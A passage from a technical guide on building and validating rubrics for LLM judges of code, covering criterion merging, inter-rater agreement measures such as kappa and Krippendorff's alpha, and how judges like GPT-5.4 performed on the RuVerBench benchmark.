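2. GPT-5.6 Sol merges the three lists by meaning, removes duplicates and settles conflicts by going back to the discussion.
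3. The same model scores every criterion from 1 to 5 on ten qualities and recommends changes.
4. It makes a recommended change only if the proposal and the discussion support it.
5. Two researchers independently check every criterion against the proposal and the discussion, then settle their disagreements.

The ten qualities would work for most code rubrics with small changes:

| Quality | What a good criterion does |
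|---|---|
| Source grounding | Follows from the proposal and the discussion |
| Stage fidelity | Tests either a fault or a solution, whichever its label says |
| Resolution status | Reflects how far the experts settled the matter |
| Issue fidelity | Keeps the experts' point, its scope and its reason |
| Substantive value | Concerns something important, such as safety or compatibility |
| Atomicity | Contains one fault or one decision |
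| Specificity | Makes sense without further context |
| Instruction form | Tells the judge what the agent must find or propose |
| Binary judgeability | Allows a reliable yes or no, even for near misses |
| Distinct contribution | Can be met independently of every other criterion |

The two researchers received 1,709 criteria that had already gone through the merge and the quality review. They still changed 412 of them, or 24%:

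| Change | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Revise the wording | 195 |
| Split | 96 |
| Merge | 46 |
| Drop | 75 |

The final rubrics contain 1,726 criteria, slightly more than before, because splitting criteria added more than merging and dropping them removed. One of the dropped criteria required a particular output mechanism that the experts had suggested but never agreed on.

Many of the 195 revisions may have been small. But the other 217 changes, about 13% of the criteria, corrected a current model's failure to split a compound criterion or remove one that was a duplicate or didn't belong. That is a good reason to have people check a merge even after a model has reviewed it. The automatic check may have been weaker because GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its own merge.

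The researchers could keep, revise, split, merge or drop a criterion, but not add one, so an objection that all three models had missed would probably stay missing. They also worked from finished criteria, which risked anchoring their judgments. In their independent passes they kept the same 1,314 criteria unchanged, which is reassuring about those criteria but doesn't show whether any were missing.

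Two human raters who applied the finished rubrics to agents' answers agreed with a kappa of 0.75, so the criteria are clear enough for people to use fairly consistently. No one has tested how much of that agreement is due to the human check, which would require having raters apply the unchecked criteria too.

The main difference from TRACE is that a reviewer can check a merged criterion in *SLR-Eval* against the comment that raised the original objection. In TRACE, the merging prompt contains only names and short descriptions of the draft criteria, so the model cannot check whether two similar descriptions refer to the same thing. A team working on bugs can usually follow *SLR-Eval*, because the team has a bug report, a repository and often a review of the merged patch. For a dataset of developers' choices, the nearest equivalent is to keep a few pairs of answers with each draft criterion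 and consult them before merging it with another.

*SLR-Eval* keeps answers from the agents under test out of every stage of its process, so a model can't shape the criteria to fit those answers. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* found that a model can do this when it writes a rubric and scores with it in one call.

### Merging too little

If a rubric contains two criteria for the same requirement, a patch gains or loses points for it twice. In the shop's example, if nobody had merged M1, M2 and the first half of H3, the rubric would have seven criteria, three of them about empty orders.

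Consider two faulty patches. The first is the one that catches every error. The second returns `None` for an empty order and otherwise computes the average itself, without `mean_or_zero`. With one point per criterion, they score as follows:

| Rubric | Catches every error | Returns `None` |
|---|---|---|
| Five merged criteria | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Seven criteria, with duplicates | 5 of 7 (71%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

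The two patches tie under the merged rubric. If the duplicate criteria are left in, the first patch scores well ahead, even though it is arguably the worse one because it hides errors.

Duplicates matter less if a patch has to meet every criterion to pass, because a patch that fails a requirement once has already failed. But each extra criterion gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a good patch meets, and its mistakes are independent, the patch passes a rubric of five criteria 77% of the time and a rubric of seven only 70% of the time. In practice the difference would be smaller, because a judge tends to make the same mistake on similar criteria.

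In TRACE, duplicates would cause a different problem, because Mittal and colleagues estimate statistically how strongly each criterion influences people's choices. Their rubric for edits has a criterion called "Robustness and Error Handling", but the description of "Data and Type Management" also mentions handling errors gracefully. If the same answers tend to score well on both, the analysis can't reliably separate their influences.

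Researchers disagree about how much overlap between criteria to remove. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that overlapping criteria distort the total score, and recommends removing redundant ones and adjusting the weights of those that remain correlated. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has models draft criteria from the standpoint of several roles, then uses a program to delete only exact copies. It argues that a model that merges similar criteria may introduce its own bias, and that if several roles raise the same point independently, the repetition may show that the point is important.

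The second reason is a good argument for recording the repetition, but not for counting it in the score. The number of times a point appears depends on how many drafts a team generates. If a model plays five roles, the ideas it tends to produce may come up five times. It is better to write one criterion, note its sources, and let people decide whether it deserves more weight. If an engineer and a model both list a point without access to each other's lists, that is stronger evidence than agreement among five roles played by one model.

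*SLR-Eval* also limits the damage from duplicates, by grouping criteria by topic and setting each topic's weight independently of how many criteria it contains. A duplicate then takes weight only from other criteria on the same topic. The paper's results suggest that weighting makes little difference to how agents rank in a large benchmark. Giving every criterion the same weight produced almost the same order of 23 agents, with a rank correlation of 0.993. However, the median rubric in that benchmark has about 28 criteria, and a duplicate matters more in a rubric with five.

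A team can find duplicates by checking whether a patch could meet one of two similar criteria and fail the other. A patch that returns `None` meets M2 but fails M1, and every patch that meets M1 also meets M2, so the rubric needs only M1. Comparing verdicts on sample patches also helps, as it does when checking a draft.

Another test is to introduce one fault into a good patch and count how many criteria fail. If several do, they may be duplicates, or one may depend on another. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* warns that such dependence multiplies the penalty for a single mistake. For example, "the patch calls `mean_or_zero`" and "the patch passes only prices to `mean_or_zero`" both fail if the patch never calls the helper. When a criterion applies only in some circumstances, the paper's solution is to mark it as conditional and leave it out of the score if the condition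 doesn't hold.

Related criteria don't always need merging. Many criteria in *SLR-Eval* come in pairs, one for finding a fault and one for proposing the right solution. An agent that misses the fault will usually fail both. But agents met only 47% of the solution criteria for faults they had found, so the second criterion measures something the first doesn't.

### Merging too much

Merging too much loses information. Suppose a model combines criteria 3 and 4 of the shop's rubric into "The patch handles errors the way the rest of the project does". As with any compound criterion, raters have no clear answer for a patch that meets only half of it. Even if they agreed on "not met", the verdict wouldn't show which half the patch had failed.

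An "and" in a criterion's name or text is a sign that it may need splitting, but the shop's example has no "and". A more reliable test is to try to describe a patch that meets only half of the criterion. If such a patch is plausible and the engineers would want to know which half it fails, the criterion needs splitting. The team can also apply the original drafts to the sample patches. If H1 and H2 lead to different verdicts on the same patch, they should not have been merged.

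In *SLR-Eval*, the researchers split 96 criteria and merged only 46, which suggests that merging too much may be the more common fault. However, some of the compound criteria probably came from the first drafts and not from the merge. Compound criteria are also easier to spot, because a reviewer can see the problem in a single sentence but has to compare criteria across a list of sometimes more than 70 entries to find a duplicate.

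When it isn't clear whether two criteria are the same, it is usually better to keep them separate under one heading. A team can later merge the two sets of verdicts or reduce their weight, but separating a merged criterion would mean judging every patch again.

After any merge or split, the team should also rerun the judge on criteria whose wording hasn't changed. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that when a judge assesses several criteria together, its verdict on one can depend on which others are in the set, even for the same answer. Merging M1 and M2 could therefore affect the verdict on `mean_or_zero`. Judging each criterion in a separate call avoids this.

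### Recording where each criterion came from

Mittal and colleagues use colours in their tables to show whether each criterion came from a model, from people or from both. This is more than many rubrics offer, but three categories are too coarse to show what each source contributed. A "human" criterion in TRACE is a point that an annotator raised and a model worded. A criterion from both sources could be an even mixture, or an engineer's precise requirement with a vague phrase added by a model. Colour is also impractical because it is lost when someone copies the table as plain text.

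A more useful record has separate entries for who raised the point and who wrote the final words. For criterion 3 of the shop's rubric, it might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Drafts | H1; the first half of M3 |
| Who raised the point | First engineer, before seeing the model's draft |
| Who wrote the final words | Model; second engineer approved them |
| Source | `average_price` before the patch, which raised an error for a missing price |
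| Reason for the change | M3 did not define "properly" |
| Version | 2 |

Dropped criteria need an entry too. If the shop later decides that an empty order should return `None`, the engineers can look up H5, see why they rejected it, and know that criterion 1 has to change.

A team can also use the record to measure what its engineers contributed, by scoring the same patches with the full rubric and again without the criteria that only people raised. For the shop, those are criteria 2 and 3. Without them, the patch that catches every error would fail only the criterion about the helper, and a version that called `mean_or_zero` inside the same `try` block would get full marks while still hiding the missing price. If removing the human criteria hardly changed any scores across many bugs, the team could reasonably have its engineers spend less time writing them. The comparison works only if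 the engineers wrote their list before seeing the model's draft.

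## Collecting human labels and measuring agreement

Once the merged rubric is frozen, people apply it to a fresh sample of code. Their settled verdicts become the reference labels for checking the LLM judge, so a wrong label can make a good judge look bad. The usual safeguard is to have at least two people label the same code and to measure how often they agree. Agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, because two people can make the same mistake. But if they often disagree, many of the labels must be wrong or open to dispute.

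### Three kinds of agreement

People may agree about which criteria belong in the rubric, whether a patch meets a criterion, or which of two patches is better overall, but agreement on one is weak evidence of agreement on the others. Suppose one patch for the online shop hides a missing price, and another computes the average without `mean_or_zero`. Two engineers may give the same verdict on every criterion and still prefer different patches, because one cares more about hidden errors and the other about the project's conventions.

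Each kind of agreement needs its own question and measure:

| What people may agree on | Question for each person | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria | Does this criterion belong in the rubric? | Kappa for keep-or-drop decisions on a fixed list; the share of matching criteria if people write their own lists |
| The verdicts | Does this patch meet this criterion? | Kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
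| The overall choice | Which patch would you rather merge? | The share of identical choices, and kappa |

Two researchers checked the criteria for *SLR-Eval*, the Google raters gave verdicts, and the TRACE annotators made overall choices, so the three projects' agreement figures aren't directly comparable.

### A labelling protocol

A sound procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose patches that nobody used to revise the rubric, and hide who or what wrote them.
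2. Run a pilot in which all the raters label the same few patches and discuss any problems. Leave these labels out of the final figures.
3. Have two people label every remaining patch independently, without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts. They answer "met", "not met" or "cannot assess".
4. Ask for a one-sentence reason for each verdict, with the relevant lines of code.
5. Calculate agreement from these first verdicts.
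6. Settle the disagreements through discussion, or let a third engineer decide. Keep the original verdicts and record what caused each disagreement.
7. Have the third engineer recheck a random sample of the verdicts on which the first two agreed.

A pilot often reveals practical problems. Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, piloted their study with two experienced graders, who asked for more information about the assignment. The main study then included the full task description and the students' starter code.

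Step 5 comes before step 6 because discussion removes the disagreements that the agreement figure is supposed to measure. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which studies social media comments about harm from AI, follows this order. Step 6 can follow *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), in which two colleagues who had not labelled the case settled disagreements about why an LLM judge had made a mistake.

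Few teams seem to take step 7, even though some errors never cause a disagreement. If each of two engineers independently misses a certain fault 20% of the time, they will disagree on 32% of the patches that contain it and both miss it in 4%. The real share of joint misses is probably higher, since a fault hard for one engineer to see is usually hard for the other too.

### When nearly all the verdicts are the same

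Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree. In this example, two engineers judge 100 patches on one criterion and agree on 92 of them. They disagree on the other eight, with each engineer passing four that the other fails.

| | Evenly split verdicts | Lopsided verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 46 | 90 |
| Both say "not met" | 46 | 2 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
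| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Agreement on "met" | 92% | 96% |
| Agreement on "not met" | 92% | 33% |

In the lopsided case, each engineer says "met" 94 times. They would agree by chance on 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887 of the patches, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

A reader who sees only the 0.29 might think that the engineers disagree about most patches, which is wrong. But the figure does reflect a real weakness. Ten patches received a "not met" from at least one engineer, and only two received it from both. The last row of the table measures this directly:

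agreement on "not met" = 2 × (both "not met") / (2 × (both "not met") + disagreements)

The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether the dogs should breed. They agreed on 88% of the dogs, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the answers were "yes". Agreement was 94% on "yes" and 22% on "no". When the researchers artificially balanced the answers and kept the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

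Kappa can be 0 even when two raters mostly agree, if one of them gives the same answer every time. For example, if one engineer marks all 100 patches "met" and the other marks 95 of them "met", they agree on 95% of the patches but kappa is 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports such zeros alongside raw agreement and Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, to put them in context.

AC1 assumes that little agreement comes from chance when one answer dominates. For the lopsided patches, it estimates chance agreement at 11% instead of 89%, which gives a score of 0.91. This is higher than the 0.84 for the evenly split patches, even though the engineers agree much less on which of the lopsided patches fail. AC1 is a reasonable supplement, but agreement on "not met" is more informative because a rubric is mainly meant to catch bad patches.

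Combining criteria can hide this problem. Suppose the engineers produce the lopsided result on a criterion that nearly every patch meets, and its mirror image on one that nearly every patch fails. Kappa is 0.29 for each criterion. The combined 200 verdicts contain 92 shared "met", 92 shared "not met" and 16 disagreements. These are the same proportions as in the evenly split column, so the combined kappa is 0.84. It is high because the engineers agree on which criterion most patches meet, even though they don't agree on which patches are the exceptions.

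A benchmark should report the counts, raw agreement, kappa and agreement on each verdict separately for every criterion. If a task-specific criterion has too few verdicts for this, the team can group it with criteria that have similar pass rates. Verdicts on the same patch are not independent, so drawing repeated random samples of whole tasks, instead of single verdicts, gives a more accurate margin of error.

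### Krippendorff's alpha

Besides graded scores and more than two raters, Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing labels. Its formula uses disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same patch, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores in the data, regardless of patch. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if two scores for the same patch differ, on average, as much as two scores picked at random.

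Suppose three engineers score how well four patches follow the project's conventions, from 0 to 2, and two scores are missing:

| Patch | First engineer | Second engineer | Third engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | – |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | – | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 |

For equally spaced scores, the disagreement between two scores is their squared difference. Patches A and C have none. Patches B and D each contain three pairs of scores, with an average squared difference of 2/3. Weighting each patch by its number of scores gives D_o = (2×0 + 3×2/3 + 2×0 + 3×2/3) / 10 = 0.4. The ten scores form 45 possible pairs, whose squared differences add up to 56, so D_e = 56/45 = 1.24. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/1.24, or 0.68.

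If the numbers were only names for categories, such as types of error, every difference would count as 1 and alpha would be 0.44. The graded version gives a higher alpha because no two engineers are more than one step apart on any patch. A third version uses ranks and suits letter grades, whose steps may not be equal. A team should choose the version before it sees the results.

Alpha is the right choice if different people label different patches and each patch has at least two labels. For two raters and yes/no verdicts, it gives almost the same result as kappa, including 0.29 for the lopsided example, so switching to alpha doesn't solve that problem. Treating "cannot assess" as a missing label removes it from the calculation, so the team should report how often raters gave that answer.

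Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.8 and advises drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. These limits are conventions. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends comparing agreement figures from similar tasks rather than treating any value as good in itself.

### How far people agree about code

In the study by Messer and colleagues, graders agreed poorly even though they shared a rubric. The graders were 28 computing students at King's College London, from third-year undergraduates to PhD students, who worked in groups of four. Every member of a group graded the same 40 first-year Java projects. Each project was a simulation of predators and prey that left the students who wrote it plenty of room for their own ideas. The graders used the course's own rubric, which has letter grades from F to A++ for four qualities.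 The table gives the average over the seven groups. AC2 is the version of AC1 for ordered scores.

| Quality | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.220 | 0.629 |
| Code elegance | 0.099 | 0.592 |
| Readability | 0.046 | 0.638 |
| Documentation | 0.055 | 0.596 |

The two measures differ so much because about 90% of the grades were B− or better. Most grades for a project were therefore fairly close together, but the graders hardly agreed on which projects were better. A benchmark has to separate good code from bad, so the low alphas are more relevant.

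The graders didn't agree with themselves either. The second batch included a project from the first, and the graders weren't told. Of the 22 people who didn't notice, only one gave it the same four grades again. Correctness grades changed by an average of 1.79 steps, where B to B+ is one step, yet 24 of the 28 graders said they had been consistent. A benchmark team can easily run the same test by hiding a few repeated patches in its sample.

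Most of these graders had never graded before, and they had 14 grades to choose from. Engineers who give yes/no verdicts on narrow criteria should reach considerably higher agreement, as the kappa of 0.75 in *SLR-Eval* suggests.

Crupi and colleagues found much higher agreement on written summaries of code. Nine people with master's degrees rated 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions, with three people rating each summary from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python on whether the summary covered what the code does, and between 0.56 and 0.62 on conciseness and ease of understanding. Alpha for coverage was only about 0.2 in an older set of summaries rated by 226 developers. Crupi and colleagues credit the higher agreement to their detailed guidelines, which described what each score meant, but a smaller and more uniform group of raters may have helped too.

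The same study used tests as the standard for generated code, so it doesn't measure how well people agree about code. Crupi and colleagues discarded 46 of 230 Java problems and 40 of 230 Python problems because the reference solution failed its own tests or an empty or dummy function passed them. GPT-4-turbo, the best LLM judge, accepted half of the Java functions that failed the remaining tests.

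In both studies, people agreed more about content and correctness than about style. Criteria about readability or elegance therefore need the most careful wording, and probably more than two raters.

### Does AI feedback improve agreement?

A study at a workshop of ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference, collected more than 2,400 ratings of model-written code in five programming languages, on qualities such as readability, modularity and style. Some raters worked alone, while others received AI feedback that explained how to apply the rubric but left the final rating to them. With the feedback, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, rose by up to 0.19. The study attributes the increase to clearer guidelines and reports that raters kept a useful diversity of opinion.

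Cronbach's alpha measures how closely raters' scores rise and fall together, not whether the scores match. If one rater gives three patches the scores 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, alpha is 1 although the raters never agree. The increase therefore shows only that the ratings moved together more closely. Better understanding of the rubric would have this effect, but so would several raters following the same AI advice, right or wrong.

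The study also found a correlation of 0.85 between readability and understandability, and presents it as a sign of coherent ratings. A high correlation is plausible because the two qualities are similar, but it could also mean that raters had stopped distinguishing between them.

Raters may well have agreed more because the feedback swayed them in the same direction, given how much GPT-4's measured accuracy rose in the earlier crowdworker experiment when people had seen its suggestions. A better test would record each rater's verdict before and after the feedback, and make some of the feedback deliberately wrong. If raters followed the wrong advice as readily as the right advice, the extra agreement would come from influence. Comparing the final ratings with those of experts who had seen no feedback would show whether the raters' judgment had improved.

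Until someone runs such a test, it seems safest to use AI feedback only in the pilot, so that it can't influence the reference labels.

### Why raters disagree

Low agreement can come from an ambiguous criterion, from evidence that someone overlooked, or from a real difference in standards. The written reasons from step 4 usually show which:

| Cause | What the reasons look like | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
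| Ambiguous criterion | The raters cite the same code but read the criterion differently | Rewrite the criterion and label the patches again |
| Overlooked evidence | One rater cites code that the other doesn't mention | Recheck the patch and correct the label |
| Different standards | The raters read the criterion alike, see the same code and still disagree | Keep the spread of opinion |

The assignments that Messer and colleagues used include all three. Their rubric gives a D for readability to a program with "more than two issues" that make it hard to understand, but doesn't define an issue. Two careful graders can therefore count differently, and only rewriting the criterion would help.

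Another program received an A+, an A and two Fs for correctness. The researchers had accidentally added files that stopped it from compiling, and later told the graders to delete them. The two graders who gave an F had probably not deleted them. Rechecking the program would have resolved the disagreement. Overlooked requirements were also the most common cause of disagreement at Google, so it makes sense to recheck the code before rewriting the criterion.

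A third program received a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+. It did everything the assignment required but opened three windows, one of them useless. Two graders treated this as a serious fault and the other two largely forgave it. The four graders disagreed about how much a bug should matter, and clearer wording or a second look might not change their minds.

After rewriting a criterion, a team should measure agreement again, if possible with new raters who took no part in the discussion.

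### One label or several?

Most benchmarks reduce each set of human verdicts to a single label by discussion or majority vote. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this can lead a team to choose the wrong LLM judge. They are concerned with cases where one annotator finds more than one answer reasonable. If the instructions allow only one answer, the annotator has to pick, and the label doesn't show that another answer was also acceptable.

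Suppose ten engineers in each of two teams judge whether a patch is "easy to follow":

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Only "met" is reasonable | 6 | 2 |
| Only "not met" is reasonable | 4 | 0 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 8 |
| Forced to choose: "met" / "not met" | 6 / 4 | 6 / 4 |

In the second team, the eight undecided engineers split evenly when they have to choose. The two teams' forced labels are then identical, but an LLM judge that answers "met" contradicts four engineers in the first team and nobody in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers alone aren't enough to distinguish such cases unless the instructions specify what to do when both answers are reasonable. They propose letting each rater mark every answer he or she finds reasonable, and they call the marked answers a response set.

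They tested the idea with nine LLM judges on 11 rating tasks, such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced answers performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. None of the tasks involved code. More importantly, the human data contained only forced answers, so the researchers had to simulate how often people would have accepted a second answer, using a range of values taken from the behaviour of LLM judges. The experiment shows that the problem could be large, but it does not measure the size of the problem among real raters.

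There are still good reasons to want a single label. An error about a missing price either reaches the caller or it doesn't, so treating an engineer's mistake about this as a legitimate view would make the labels worse. A must-have criterion also has to produce a pass or a fail. And if raters can always answer "both", some may use it to avoid reading difficult code.

On the other hand, forcing annotators to agree on one label gives false precision when the criterion is a matter of taste. The label may depend on who argued more confidently, and the LLM judge is then marked wrong for an answer that half the engineers would defend. Messer's graders were inconsistent with each other and even with themselves, which is another reason to doubt that every piece of code has one correct grade.

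Raters should settle on one label for behaviour and other checkable facts, but for style and overall preference it is better to keep every rater's answer and let raters mark both options as reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues compared forced answers, where a rater must pick one option, with response sets, where a rater marks every reasonable option. They found that collecting both for a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item, so the extra work can be modest. If even that is impossible, they recommend comparing the judge with the full distribution of forced answers instead of the majority answer.

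If many raters find both answers reasonable on a must-have criterion, the team should clarify the criterion or stop treating it as a must-have. The project's maintainers can also set a rule, for example that code must use a helper function such as `mean_or_zero` wherever it fits. Raters then have to apply the rule even if they disagree with it, so a single label is fair again.

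## Checking the LLM judge against the human labels

Once the reference labels are settled, a team can run the LLM judge on the same patches and count how often its verdicts match the labels. This agreement rate shows how far to trust the judge on patches without human labels, and whether a change to its prompt helps.

### One criterion, one verdict

Each call to the judge usually contains the task, the code, one criterion and rules for deciding. For the online shop, the call includes the bug report, the patch, the neighbouring functions and a criterion such as "If an item has no price, the resulting error reaches the caller". The judge writes a short reason and answers "met" or "not met", and a program compares the answer with the human label.

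Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 judges this way. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 pairs of a model's output and one criterion. In 843 of them, the output is the full record of a coding agent working in a repository, including its messages, tool calls and their results. These records average 49,400 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest run to 180 turns. The other pairs use research reports written by AI, which average 7,100 tokens.

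The judges need the whole record because many of the coding criteria concern how the agent worked, such as whether it read a file before editing it. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on missing information. RuVerBench therefore tests judges on fairly clear requirements and provides little evidence of how well they assess matters of taste such as readability.

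Hired annotators and an internal group each labelled every pair, without seeing the other group's labels or the judges' verdicts. The hired team for coding had outperformed four others in a pilot. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of all pairs, with a kappa of 0.808, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

### Balanced accuracy

The coding agents met 698 of the criteria and failed 145. A judge that always answered "met" would be right 83% of the time without reading anything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the two kinds of criteria equal weight:

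balanced accuracy = (share of met criteria judged "met" + share of unmet criteria judged "not met") / 2

Suppose two judges each give 100 verdicts on criteria of which 80 are met and 20 are not:

| | Lenient judge | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right on met criteria | 76 of 80 (95%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Right on unmet criteria | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Plain accuracy | 88% | 86% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 87.5% |

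The lenient judge has the higher plain accuracy but misses eight of the 20 faults. A judge that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

When faults are rare, a judge with high balanced accuracy can still raise many false alarms. In RuVerBench's coding part, a judge that was right 90% of the time on both met and unmet criteria would correctly report about 130 faults but also reject about 70 criteria that the agents had met, so roughly a third of its "not met" verdicts would be wrong. A team that acts on single verdicts, for example by sending patches back to an agent, needs to know this share as well as the balanced accuracy.

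### How the judges did on coding

Peng and colleagues calculate balanced accuracy separately for four categories of criteria, then average the results. "Task" covers the requested behaviour and code, "planning" covers how the agent tracks its progress, "tools" covers correct tool use, and "rules" covers safety, project and communication rules. The table shows some of the judges.

| Judge | Task | Rules | Tools | Planning | Average of the four |
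|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 92.6 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 84.7 | 87.3 | 90.3 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.5 | 89.0 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82.7 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 84.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 72.1 | 87.8 | 83.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 87.1 | 79.0 | 81.8 | 75.3 | 80.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 75.6 | 73.6 | 74.4 | 77.1 |

A different judge comes first in each category, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is about 14 points worse on tools than on task or rules. A team whose rubric contains mostly one kind of criterion should therefore choose the judge that does best on that kind.

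GPT-5.4 had the best overall score of the LLM judges, 89.4, which is close to the human average of 90.5. That average combines two quite different scores, 94.8 for the hired annotators and 86.2 for the internal group, so GPT-5.4 did better than the internal group but clearly worse than the hired annotators.

The comparison also favours the human annotators over the LLM judge. Where the two groups of annotators agreed, their shared answer became the reference label, so if both made the same mistake, they are scored as correct and a judge that gave the right answer is scored as wrong. Where they disagreed, one group was right by definition, since only two answers were possible. The human score therefore largely reflects how often the two groups agreed.

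Small differences between judges' scores mean little here. Planning criteria make up about 90 of the 843 pairs, and if unmet criteria are spread evenly across the categories, about 15 of those 90 are unmet. One wrong verdict among those 15 lowers the planning score by about three points and the overall score by almost one.

The judges did better on the research reports, where Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 94.7 and eight others also scored above 90. Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to the coding records being long and disorderly, because agents try things, fail, backtrack and repair. This is plausible, but the two parts of the benchmark also use different kinds of criteria, which may also contribute to the gap.

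These judges date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer models have replaced them. The newer models may well be more accurate, but there seem to be no published RuVerBench scores for them.

### Where the judges went wrong

Peng and colleagues read through the leading judges' errors and found two main patterns. In one, the judge accepted partial evidence as full compliance. For example, one criterion required the agent to combine similar tests into a single parameterised test, which runs the same check on several inputs. GPT-5.4 marked the criterion "met" because the agent had combined some tests, although other repetitive tests remained.

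In the second pattern, the judge added a requirement that the criterion didn't contain. On coding, GPT-5.4 often did this by treating a step as required when it was optional or its condition had never arisen. The prompt may have contributed, since it allowed only "success" and "fail". Adding a third answer for criteria that don't apply would be easy to test.

A judge can also apply its own standard of good behaviour instead of the criterion. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro approved an answer in English because the user had written in English. Replying in the user's language would be sensible in most conversations, but here it broke the criterion.

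GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 made mostly different mistakes. On coding, their sets of errors overlapped by only 20.6% on average. GPT-5.4 was generally strict, while the other two were more likely to overlook a missing step. A vote among the three might therefore correct many errors made by a single judge, but Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by the same judge.

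### Prompt wording, batching and voting

To save money, Peng and colleagues tested changes to the judging procedure on a fifth of the benchmark, using six judges, none of them from the top three. In one alternative prompt, they told the judge to accept any equivalent way of meeting a criterion. In a stricter one, they told it to answer "met" only for explicit and complete compliance. They also tried voting, in which the same judge answered several times and the majority verdict counted. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy on coding, in points.

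| Judge | Flexible prompt | Strict prompt | Three votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −2.5 | −9.2 | +2.3 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −8.1 | −1.0 | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.1 | −4.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −5.6 | +8.5 | +0.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −5.2 | +11.8 | +1.7 | +2.9 |

The best prompt wording seems to differ from judge to judge, so a team has to test its prompt again whenever it changes the model. Peng and colleagues conclude instead that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording. The two weakest judges did gain most from the strict prompt, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost more than nine points with it.

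The sample was also small, at about 170 pairs (a fifth of the coding part), of which perhaps three are unmet planning criteria. Changing the verdict on one of those three would move the overall score by about four points. A handful of unusual criteria might therefore explain the larger changes in score. Random variation in the judge's answers doesn't explain them, because scores varied little when the same judge repeated the same prompt.

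Batching, or asking about several criteria in one call, lowered accuracy much more. With two criteria per call, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points on coding and Seed 2.0 Pro lost 1.9. With four or five, every judge lost accuracy, often more than ten points. On the research reports, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

These results support Rao and Callison-Burch's advice to use a separate call for each criterion, at least for long records. Five separate calls process a 49,400-token record five times, which is expensive. A short patch is closer in length to the research reports, so batching the criteria may be acceptable for short patches, but a team should first compare both methods on its own labels.

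Voting helps only if the judge is usually right about a criterion. If each answer is correct with probability p, and the answers are independent, the majority of three is correct with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The same reasoning gives the other columns:

| Chance that one answer is right | Three votes | Five votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

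Most of the benefit comes from the first three to five votes. After that, more votes mainly confirm the judge's consistent mistakes, which probably explains why GPT-OSS-120B got worse. Over nine runs, it was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the coding criteria. If a judge repeatedly gives the same wrong answer on a criterion, that criterion needs clearer wording or a different judge.

### Revising the judge's instructions

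RuVerBench tests judges with fixed criteria. Shi and colleagues, the team behind *Trace2Eval*, instead used human scores to improve the judge's instructions. They calibrated it on the rubric's 11 qualities, scored from 0 to 2, as follows:

1. Two people with software development experience independently scored the same results and gave reasons.
2. The team compared the scores, clarified the rubric where the two had read it differently, and had them score again.
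3. A third person read both sets of scores and reasons, inspected each result and set the reference score.
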